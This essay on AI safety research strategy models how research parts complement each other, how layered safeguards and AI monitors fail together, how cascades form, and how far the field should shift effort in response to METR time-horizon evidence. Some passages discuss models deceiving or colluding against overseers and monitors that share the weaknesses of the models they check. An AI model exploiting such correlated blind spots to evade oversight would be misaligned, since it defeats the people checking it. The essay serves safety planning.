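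The two teams now compete only for researchers, since both draw on the same 100 people. Each person working on the first part adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success when the second part has 10 researchers, and 0.5 points when it has 50. A team on the first part should therefore welcome newcomers to the second, and at a 90/10 split it should even be willing to give up some of its own members.

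A balanced split can be unequal. If 20 people were enough to make the second part certain, the best split would be 80/20, with an 80% chance of success.

Debate itself has more than two necessary parts. Buhl and colleagues wrote a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has continued until both debaters play close to their best.
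2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from creeping up.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

If three of these claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the fourth has a 40% chance, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 20%. Raising the weak claim's probability by ten points brings that to 26%, while raising a strong claim's by ten points brings it to only 23%. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines, partly because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

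Researchers can't easily tell which part is weakest. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2025 that "the most useful research depends on what others are doing", and that the dependencies are hard to spot. People therefore choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter just as much. The team's remedy is to sketch the whole safety case first and then fund outside specialists to fill the gaps. It thought the existing problems could occupy about ten times as many theorists, most working in parallel, which, if right, means these problems are far from crowded.

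Such a plan is also partly protected if debate fails. A commenter on the announcement did not expect debate to succeed, but was glad that work on many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway.

### How one exit can cause another

Complementarity makes entry helpful but also exit harmful, so premise 4 holds in its strong form even without a market price. If 40 of the 50 people on the second part leave the field, the chance of success drops from 25% to 5%, and the work of the 50 people on the first part loses most of its value.

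An economic model suggests that the damage could spread. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models how much effort people put into keeping a computer system reliable when each bears the burden of their own effort. Suppose one person thinks the system is worth up to 60 hours of work and another thinks it is worth up to 40. If reliability depends on their total effort, the first person does all 60 hours and the second does none. If the first cuts back to 10, the second does 30.

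If reliability depends on whoever does least, neither person has a reason to do more than the other. They may both settle at any level from zero to 40 hours, and if one drops to 10, so does the other. One person's departure can therefore lead others to do less when every part is necessary, whereas people working on substitutes tend to make up for the loss.

Two things could stop this in research. The first is that groups may be able to see what others choose. In Varian's model, if one person moves first and the other can see it, they settle at 40 hours, the best of the possible outcomes. Premise 2, that groups can't see one another's choices, therefore matters more for complements than for substitutes. The second is that researchers can move between parts. After 40 people have left the second part, someone who moves there from the first raises the chance of success from 5% to about 5.4%.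 A neglected part therefore attracts people who care about the result, whereas a falling price forces leveraged investors out. But the people who move need the right skills, and a team that studies neural networks may not be able to replace one that proves theorems about debate.

### When layers fail together

Three layers of protection might each fail 10% of the time, with harm occurring only if all three fail. If they fail independently, harm occurs 0.1% of the time.

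Suppose instead that some common cause, with a probability of 5%, defeats every layer. To keep each layer's total failure rate at 10%, it must fail about 5.3% of the time when the common cause is absent. The chance that all three fail is then

$$0.05+0.95\times0.0526^3\approx0.0501$$

or about 5%, which is 50 times as high. Further layers of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
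|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

A fourth layer that failed 20% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the last figure to 1%. It would be a far more useful addition than any of the others, even though it would be less reliable on its own.

Software engineers have tested whether programs written by separate teams fail independently. In 1986, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It tested 48 working programs, produced with various agents, models and programming languages, on a million test cases each. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these cases,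 compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which was the same for every agent.

Backup still helped even though the programs' failures weren't independent. Ron and colleagues found that majority voting among three programs cut average failures by about two-thirds, from 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a trio. About two-thirds of the possible trios failed no tests. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed fewer than one test.

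Many proposed safety layers use one AI model to check another, so they can fail together if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have made the same mistake.

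In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical for human forecasters. If three forecasters have errors of equal size with correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction $(1+2\rho)/3$ of the error variance. That fraction is 47% at a correlation of 0.2 and 85% at 0.77, so averaging the three models' forecasts is not much better than using one model's.

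These results come from older models and ordinary questions, not from attempts to deceive a monitor. But the trend is discouraging, and training practices may strengthen it. Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of a few leading ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the smaller models can inherit the leading models' weaknesses. A company could therefore buy its monitor from a different developer and still get one with the same weaknesses as the model it monitors.

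### Which alignment techniques share failures

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, tries to map such overlaps across alignment research by comparing seven techniques. Three of them fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with a model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on imperfect supervision from a weaker one.

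The others are debate, iterated amplification, representation engineering and Scientist AI. Iterated amplification trains a model on the results of amplification and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals in the world.

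Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- **Cost:** developers won't accept the expense or loss of performance that it requires.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training in bad behaviour spreads to other behaviour.
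- **Judging:** checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

They ran no experiments. For each technique and condition, they used published work to argue whether there would be a non-negligible chance of failure. For example, high capability defeats RLHF because people can't rate work they don't understand, but collusion doesn't, because the feedback comes directly from people. In their summary, a cross marks a likely weakness and a question mark an unclear case:

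| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | | ✗ | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | | | ✗ | | | | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | | ? | | | |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | | | | | | ✗ |

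The three cheap techniques are vulnerable to almost the same failures, so Dung and Mai consider it very risky to rely on them alone. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses but cost a lot, which makes companies in a race unlikely to adopt them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them instead, and prefer Scientist AI because it doesn't depend on human labelling. They also want more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because they think the two together would prevent almost all the failures they list. They also prioritise research on generalisation, because poor generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

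The map is too rough to use in the layers calculation, because a cross doesn't show how likely a condition is or how often it would defeat the technique. The paper's discussion is also harsher than the summary in places. According to the discussion, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its crosses from two to four, and high capability is a weakness of Scientist AI.

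A model could also defeat the combination of debate and representation engineering through deception and collusion. If it learned early to deceive, it could get past representation engineering, and if it also colluded with its opponent, it could get past debate. Deception and collusion seem quite likely to occur together, but the summary lists only dangerous generalisation as defeating both methods.

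This kind of overlap is a correlation between methods, and it can be high even when researchers are well spread out. If a third of a field's researchers worked on each of RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, the field would look diverse in a headcount, but its finished techniques would still tend to fail together. Conversely, one company could develop two techniques with unrelated weaknesses.

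### What groups gain from company

Researchers on the same agenda can use one another's tools and results. Kim and colleagues could compare hundreds of models because two public leaderboards had already recorded their answers. They generated their own data only for a smaller test, in which 20 models rated job applicants. A separate study from about the same time, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes the result easier to believe. Replication can also come much later, as when Ron and colleagues reused a specification and test procedure from the 1980s.

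A fault in a shared tool can affect all the work that relies on it. Both of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used take questions from the same collection, so a mistake in its answer key could make two models that answered correctly appear to have made the same error. Errors were also correlated in the job-applicant test, which didn't use that collection, so answer-key mistakes are a less likely explanation.

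Having colleagues matters most when an agenda is small. The interpretability researcher who objected to the comparison with finance also expected returns to increase at first, because it is very hard to do research alone. Suppose an agenda's output grows with the square of its headcount until it has ten people. Ten people then produce 100 units, or 10 each. If four leave, the remaining six produce only 36, or 6 each, and some of them may then leave too. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a theoretical agenda with a handful of researchers than for one with 500, where losing four would make little difference.

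The same arithmetic is also a reason not to spread people too thinly. If the roughly 600 technical researchers in the September 2025 count were split equally among the Shallow Review's 70 or so agendas, each agenda would have fewer than nine.

Similarity between AI companies can also be an advantage. The leading ones mostly train the same broad type of neural network on much the same text, so a safety finding about one company's models has a good chance of applying to the others. If each company used a different design, interpretability researchers would have to start again with each.

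Some people in the field add that similarity makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose each of four companies has a 10% chance of building a system that causes one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company builds such a system is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. If the same flaw would determine the outcome at all four, the chance is 10%. Independence makes layered safeguards more reliable because harm requires every layer to fail, but it raises the risk here because one company's failure is enough.

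That argument assumes the other companies' safe systems couldn't contain a dangerous one. If they could, so that a catastrophe required all four systems to be dangerous, independent designs would reduce the risk from 10% to 0.01%. A shared flaw would also leave nobody with a sound system to fall back on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem that already exists: a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect them all, and even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

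Models with similar designs may not be equally safe. Companies train them further on different data for different tasks, and some researchers expect this later training to have a large effect on safety. If they are right, a finding about the shared design would still apply to every company, but each would also have to check whether its own training had introduced a flaw.

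## When it is right for everyone to respond to the same signal

Groups can move together because they have all understood something correctly. If a large trial found that a drug was dangerous, doctors everywhere would stop prescribing it, and patients would gain nothing if a few doctors carried on for the sake of variety. Premise 3 of the crowding argument is that a common shock makes safety groups move together, and premise 5 is that such movement is a sign of fragility. Whether joint movement makes a field fragile depends on what caused it, and on whether groups that come to agree also start doing the same work.

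### Why groups change course at the same time

The simplest reason groups make the same choice is that they face similar decisions and respond to the same good public evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani and Sunil Sharma call this "spurious herding" because it looks like herding, although the groups aren't copying each other.

In an information cascade, people copy what earlier groups chose, assuming those groups had good reasons, and ignore their own evidence. People may also copy others because being wrong alone damages a reputation more than being wrong along with others.

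From outside, all of these look like a run of groups making the same change within a few months. Some questions can separate them:

| Question | Common response | Information cascade | Safety in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the group switch without seeing others switch? | Yes | Often not | Rarely |
| Would its members give the same view in an anonymous survey? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| What follows from modest evidence against the switch? | A small move back | Later groups may go the other way | Little, until respected groups move |

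The first question is the most useful, but nobody can answer it reliably afterwards, because people who copied may sincerely remember deciding for themselves. It helps if groups write down their views before hearing anyone else's, as the raters of research proposals did in the *TASTE* study.

Real cases usually mix evidence about AI with evidence about what other people believe. In early 2025, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that recent developments had made many AI governance strategies obsolete, and probably some technical ones too. Its evidence included a new OpenAI model's score of 25% on a very hard mathematics benchmark, and the fact that nearly everyone the writer knew who had expected a long wait for advanced AI now expected a shorter one. If those people had changed their minds because of the same benchmark results, a reader who counts both is counting the results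 twice. The essay acknowledged a risk of groupthink.

It also drew conclusions about what to do, including that outsiders would have less access to the best models and that jobs inside the leading AI companies mattered more. A commenter disagreed because freely available models had come closer to the best ones and researchers inside the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research. Groups can all be right to take a signal seriously and still be wrong about what work to do in response.

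### What copying does to a field's judgement

Suppose groups choose in turn between two agendas, one of which is better. Each group has private evidence that points to the better agenda 70% of the time, and can see what earlier groups chose but not why.

The first group follows its own evidence, and later groups do the same while the agendas are level or one leads by a single group. (A group whose evidence cancels the lead could go either way, so we assume it follows its own evidence.) Once one agenda leads by two, a group whose own evidence favours the other agenda has two pieces of evidence against its one, and it has a 70% chance of being right if it joins the leading agenda. Every later group reasons the same way, so they all join.

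To find how often this ends badly, take the groups two at a time. Both members of a pair choose the better agenda with probability $0.7^2=0.49$ and the worse one with probability $0.3^2=0.09$. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts level again. The chance that the field settles on the worse agenda is therefore

$$\frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09}\approx 0.16$$

If eleven groups instead shared their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. The cascade is about as accurate as a majority vote among five groups, and it would be no more accurate with a thousand groups, because on average only three or four of them use their own evidence before the copying starts.

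A cascade is also easy to upset. However many groups have joined the leading agenda, the visible evidence for it is still a lead of two. One contrary public result, as informative as a single group's private evidence, cuts the lead to one, and the next groups start using their own evidence again. If the field had settled on the worse agenda, the groups still to choose now have a 59% chance of settling on the better one. If it had settled on the better agenda, they have a 5% chance of settling on the worse.

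This fragility is real, and it can arise without prices or loans. A hundred groups can look like overwhelming support for an agenda even when that support is so thin that one modest result could reverse the trend. But unlike a fire sale, the reversal would usually be an improvement.

Cascades depend on people seeing others' choices without the evidence behind them. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published their reasons for changing direction, so other groups could judge those reasons. A group that drops a line of work without explanation is more likely to start a cascade, as is a forecast published without its reasoning. One researcher who expects a longer wait for advanced AI gave probabilities only reluctantly, partly because a number without its reasoning can feed a cascade.

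Agreement is much stronger evidence when groups reach it independently than when they copy each other. In the example, a conclusion that three groups reach from separate evidence is right 93% of the time, compared with 70% if the second and third groups copied the first. People often defend researchers who converge on these grounds. One alignment researcher said in an interview that three people had started in extremely different places and ended up on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. A reader of the interview felt that such researchers should not look for different approaches just to diversify the field's bets.

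That seems right if the three were independent, but starting in different places doesn't guarantee independence. The same researcher said people's views tend to become more alike the longer they stay in the field. They may be learning the same truth or absorbing one another's opinions, and those who never came to agree may have left.

### How far a field should move on good evidence

Now suppose nobody copies and the evidence is good. A field has to divide its effort between work that helps if advanced AI arrives soon ("short timelines") and work that helps if it arrives late. It starts with a 30% belief in short timelines. Then a signal appears that would appear 80% of the time if timelines are short and 20% of the time if they are long. The belief should rise to

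$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx 0.63$$

Everybody in the field should now think short timelines more likely than not, but it doesn't follow that everybody should work on them. Let $s$ be the share of effort that goes to short timelines, and let the value of work grow with the square root of the effort put into it, so that the first people in an area add more than later ones. If $b$ is the belief in short timelines, the expected value of the field's work is

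$$b\sqrt{s}+(1-b)\sqrt{1-s}$$

which is highest when

$$s=\frac{b^2}{b^2+(1-b)^2}$$

Before the signal, the best share was about 16%. Afterwards it is about 75%. These are the results of moving that far, moving everyone and moving no one:

| Response to the signal | Share on short timelines | Value if short | Value if long | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 16% | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
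| Best division | 75% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Everybody moves | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

In the best division of effort, most of the field has changed course at the same time for the same reason, so this correlated switching is correct. A field whose researchers stayed put because they worried about crowding would do worst of all.

The quarter who keep working on long timelines can agree completely with the rest of the field about the future. They can accept the 63% figure and still choose this work because they add more where few people are working.

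Reaching that division is harder than agreeing, because groups may all follow the more likely case, as the chemists do in Kitcher's example. The researcher who was reluctant to publish probabilities argued that even if the consensus about timelines is exactly right, funders who each pay for the few projects at the top of their lists will together overfund the fast projects and give the slow ones nothing.

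Disagreement can produce the right division of work by accident. If a quarter of the groups distrusted the signal and carried on with slower work, the field would get its 0.73. If better evidence then convinced those groups, the field might have to start dividing the work deliberately.

The answer depends on the square root, which is an assumption. Effort could instead be raised to another power. With a power of 1, returns don't diminish at all, and the smaller the power, the faster they diminish.

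| Power | Best share before the signal | Best share after it | Value at best share | Value if everybody moves | Value if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 67% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 75% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Having everyone respond to the same signal is worse than ignoring it when returns diminish very fast, but does almost no harm when they barely diminish. In every row of the table, the field should shift a large part of its effort, so the only dispute is how many people, if any, should stay on their current work.

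The table also assumes that success is equally valuable whether timelines are short or long. The 2025 essay suggested that even a 30% chance of advanced AI within four years could make that scenario a top priority, partly because short-timeline futures come first. Under the square-root rule, a 30% chance justifies putting half the effort into short timelines only if success there is worth about 2.3 times as much as success in a long-timeline future. That may be true, but it is a claim about value that better forecasts cannot settle.

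### METR's time horizon as a signal

The best-known capability signal is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

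The latest figures are from November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

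That is strong evidence of rapid progress, but the rest of the title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the method shows some of the reasons. METR times professionals on most of its tasks, estimates the rest, and lets each model attempt every task several times. In the version that it used until this year's update, it then fitted the curve

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

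where $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is its horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer.

Such a curve can give a lower estimate when a model's results improve. In March, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the curve slope more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. METR thought the choice of tasks affected the estimate more than any of the statistical choices did, often by a factor of two in either direction.

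Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

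The new tasks help measure long time horizons. METR had warned in May that its old set was unreliable above 16 hours. But the new tasks don't measure how well AI does at work that no program can score, so METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

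How far a group should change its strategy depends heavily on how likely these results would be if timelines were long. The worked example put that at 20%. Someone who thinks AI could master checkable tasks and then stall for years on judgement might put it at 60%. Belief in short timelines would then rise only from 30% to 36%, and the best share of effort from 16% to 25%. Two groups can therefore accept every number METR published and still disagree about how much to change their strategies.

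### What Patel and Erdil make of the evidence

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, a week before METR published its new horizons, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

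Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. Patel agrees with Toby Ord that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but replies that it solved the prize problem without that ability. Patel thinks AI research should suit AI even better, because companies mainly care whether a new training method works, and an experiment can check that. If Patel is right, progress on checkable tasks is strong evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

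METR's evaluation-design test counts somewhat against Patel's view, since designing evaluations is part of AI research and no experiment quickly shows whether a design is good. Newsroom America also describes a report from OpenAI that its models do worse on real tasks set by employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set, which counts somewhat against Patel's view too. But AI went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year, which suggests that it could learn to do this work.

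Patel may have been responding both to the evidence and to other people. Much of the evidence is public, including Anthropic's figure that Claude leads more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But Patel also spent three months debating the question with others and relied on a conclusion that outsiders cannot fully check.

That conclusion comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to the company's internal data. METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but only part of the basis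 for it, and cascades form under these conditions. If a thousand readers accept the conclusion on trust, their agreement adds no evidence to METR's own judgement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the assessment persuaded many people to expect advanced AI sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz's own expectations changed only slightly, having already changed a lot in response to earlier evidence. When people respond to the same signal, they should adjust their views by different amounts because they knew different amounts beforehand, and a report that confirms what someone expected should barely change that person's view.

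The same measure can even push people in opposite directions. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. A reader who had expected the old trend to continue would have found this surprisingly fast. But Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by then, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached only about 2 hours 17 minutes.

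Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same year of progress as Patel but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will go far beyond human experts within three years through better software alone. In this scenario, AI systems with a roughly fixed supply of computing power keep making AI research more efficient, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argues the other side, puts the chance of the software scenario above 50%.

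The difference between a 20% and a 50% chance of short timelines is large under the square-root rule, though the two people agreed it was not huge. The rule assigns 6% of the field's effort to short timelines at 20% and half at 50%. If half the field followed each forecast, 28% of its effort would go to short timelines, close to the 22% the rule gives for the average of the two forecasts. The field could therefore divide its work sensibly without either person changing their forecast.

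They also agreed on some of what to do. Both think the world lacks a serious plan, and that hostility towards China is a mistake if a global treaty may be necessary. People who agree about timelines can still do different work, and work that is useful whichever timeline is right can be supported by those who disagree.

### One measure and one shared error

The strongest reason to worry about everyone moving together is that so many people read the same chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the people who wrote a prominent scenario for rapid AI progress called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and that a Google DeepMind engineer described it as many people's first introduction to the case for taking AI seriously. If the chart is wrong, all its readers will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement won't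 reveal the error.

People who rely on the same signal can share its errors, and this has already happened on a small scale. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's statistical model made its time-horizon estimates for recent models too high, so everyone who used those estimates had the same error. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%.

How much such an error matters depends on its kind. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend keeps its slope and the dates move. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of two delays any given horizon by 3.6 months. Here is the same sum for some errors that people have found or suggested:

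| Possible error | Horizons too long by a factor of | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The statistical mistake corrected in March | 1.25 | 1.2 months |
| Human task times all wrong by the typical gap between two people | 2.3 | 4.3 months |
| Real work much harder than test tasks | 33 | 18 months |

The second figure comes from *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error of this kind could also make the horizons too short. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's better human testers took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

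The third comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The 18-month delay is calculated as if both kinds of horizon grow equally fast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

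So the most worrying error, more than any in METR's statistics, is that readers may mistake a good measure of checkable software tasks for a measure of everything else. METR (2026) tried to prevent this in January by publishing a list of things that time horizons do not show. It also reported an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an uncertainty range from under 2 hours to more than 20.

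Even careful readers can give one new estimate too much weight. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative, while acknowledging that the true figure for the new model could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. If it were 5, the model would barely have improved on its predecessor's 5 hours or so, and the forecast would have needed little change.

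The possibility of a shared error is a reason for every group to respond less to the signal, not for some groups to ignore it. If the measure in the worked example had a 25% chance of being faulty in a way that made it point to short timelines regardless of the truth, the signal would appear 85% of the time if timelines are short and 40% of the time if they are long. Belief in short timelines would then rise from 30% to 48% instead of 63%, and the best share of effort to spend on them would be 45% instead of 75%. Groups can make this correction without knowing what the fault is. Groups that keep working on long timelines also limit the damage if the signal is misleading. Even with 75% of effort on short timelines, the field still gets half the possible value if timelines turn out to be long.

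Other measures help to the extent that they could be wrong for different reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used four measures to check whether progress had sped up since 2023. Three showed strong evidence that it had, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But one of the three was METR's horizon, another was an index of mathematics benchmarks, and all three rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. They provide some protection against a mistake in METR's calculations, but very little against the possibility that such tasks are a poor guide to AI research.

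Treating them as fully separate would lead the field to move too much effort. In the worked example, a second independent signal as strong as the first would raise belief in short timelines from 63% to 87% and the best share of effort to 98%. If the second signal only repeats the first, the right belief is still 63%, and a field that moves 98% of its effort gets an expected value of 0.68 instead of 0.73. Data on real work inside companies are more useful because they can differ from the benchmark results, as Naam's comparison shows.

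## How research fields converge too early without any market

A field can share all its evidence, interpret it correctly and still settle on the wrong method. This can happen when everyone stops testing a method once it looks worse than the alternative. The method then produces no more results, so if the early ones were unlucky, nothing corrects them. The mistake doesn't require people to copy choices without seeing the reasons for them, as they do in an information cascade.

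This lost learning is the strongest reply to the objections in earlier sections because it can happen without prices, loans or panics. It also supports premise 5 of the crowding argument, that the field should pay for diversity, even if premise 4 is false and no group's exit hurts the others.

### How good evidence can mislead everyone

Suppose four teams of doctors can use an old treatment, which works for 50% of patients, or a new one, which works for either 60% or 40%. The true figure is 60%. The teams start out 80% sure that the new treatment is better, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If a team drops the treatment once it seems more likely to be worse than better, it will give up when failures outnumber successes by four. The chance that this ever happens is

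$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^4\approx 0.20$$

If the teams share every result immediately, they always hold the same belief, so there is a 20% chance that they all abandon the better treatment. From then on they see only results from the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one.

If the teams instead work separately and compare results after a few hundred patients each, each team still has a 20% chance of giving up, but all four do so only 0.15% of the time. If even one team carries on, its results will convince the others. The teams do have to compare results eventually, because otherwise a fifth of them on average would use the worse treatment forever.

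The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in 2007 and 2010 with simulated networks of scientists. In the simpler version, method A succeeds 50% of the time and method B 50.1%, but the scientists know only that B's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation repeats these steps:

1. Each scientist uses whichever method they currently think is better, 1,000 times.
2. They see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
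3. They update their belief about B by Bayes's rule, as the doctors did.

The simulation ends when everyone uses A, so nobody is learning about B, or when everyone is almost certain that B is better. Zollman compared networks in which every scientist sees everyone's results with rings in which each sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected scientists agreed sooner but were more often wrong, because one unlucky batch of results could make them all stop using B at once. In a ring, the same batch reached only three people, and the rest kept testing B.

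Strong initial beliefs also protected the connected scientists by making them slower to give up on B. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough to test the options properly and then ends.

### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. From the 1870s, researchers disagreed about whether bacteria or acid caused ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 people, but his staining method was poor at detecting the species responsible. In Zollman's account, this convincing and widely read study led researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis.

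A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that these bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

Palmer's study may not have been what turned researchers away from bacteria. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examined 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, whereas 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers seem to have lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published his study. Other researchers had failed to reproduce the early bacterial findings, an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work,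 and many doctors blamed stress. The search could have missed work in other languages, but it would have to have missed a lot for Palmer's study to have been the turning point.

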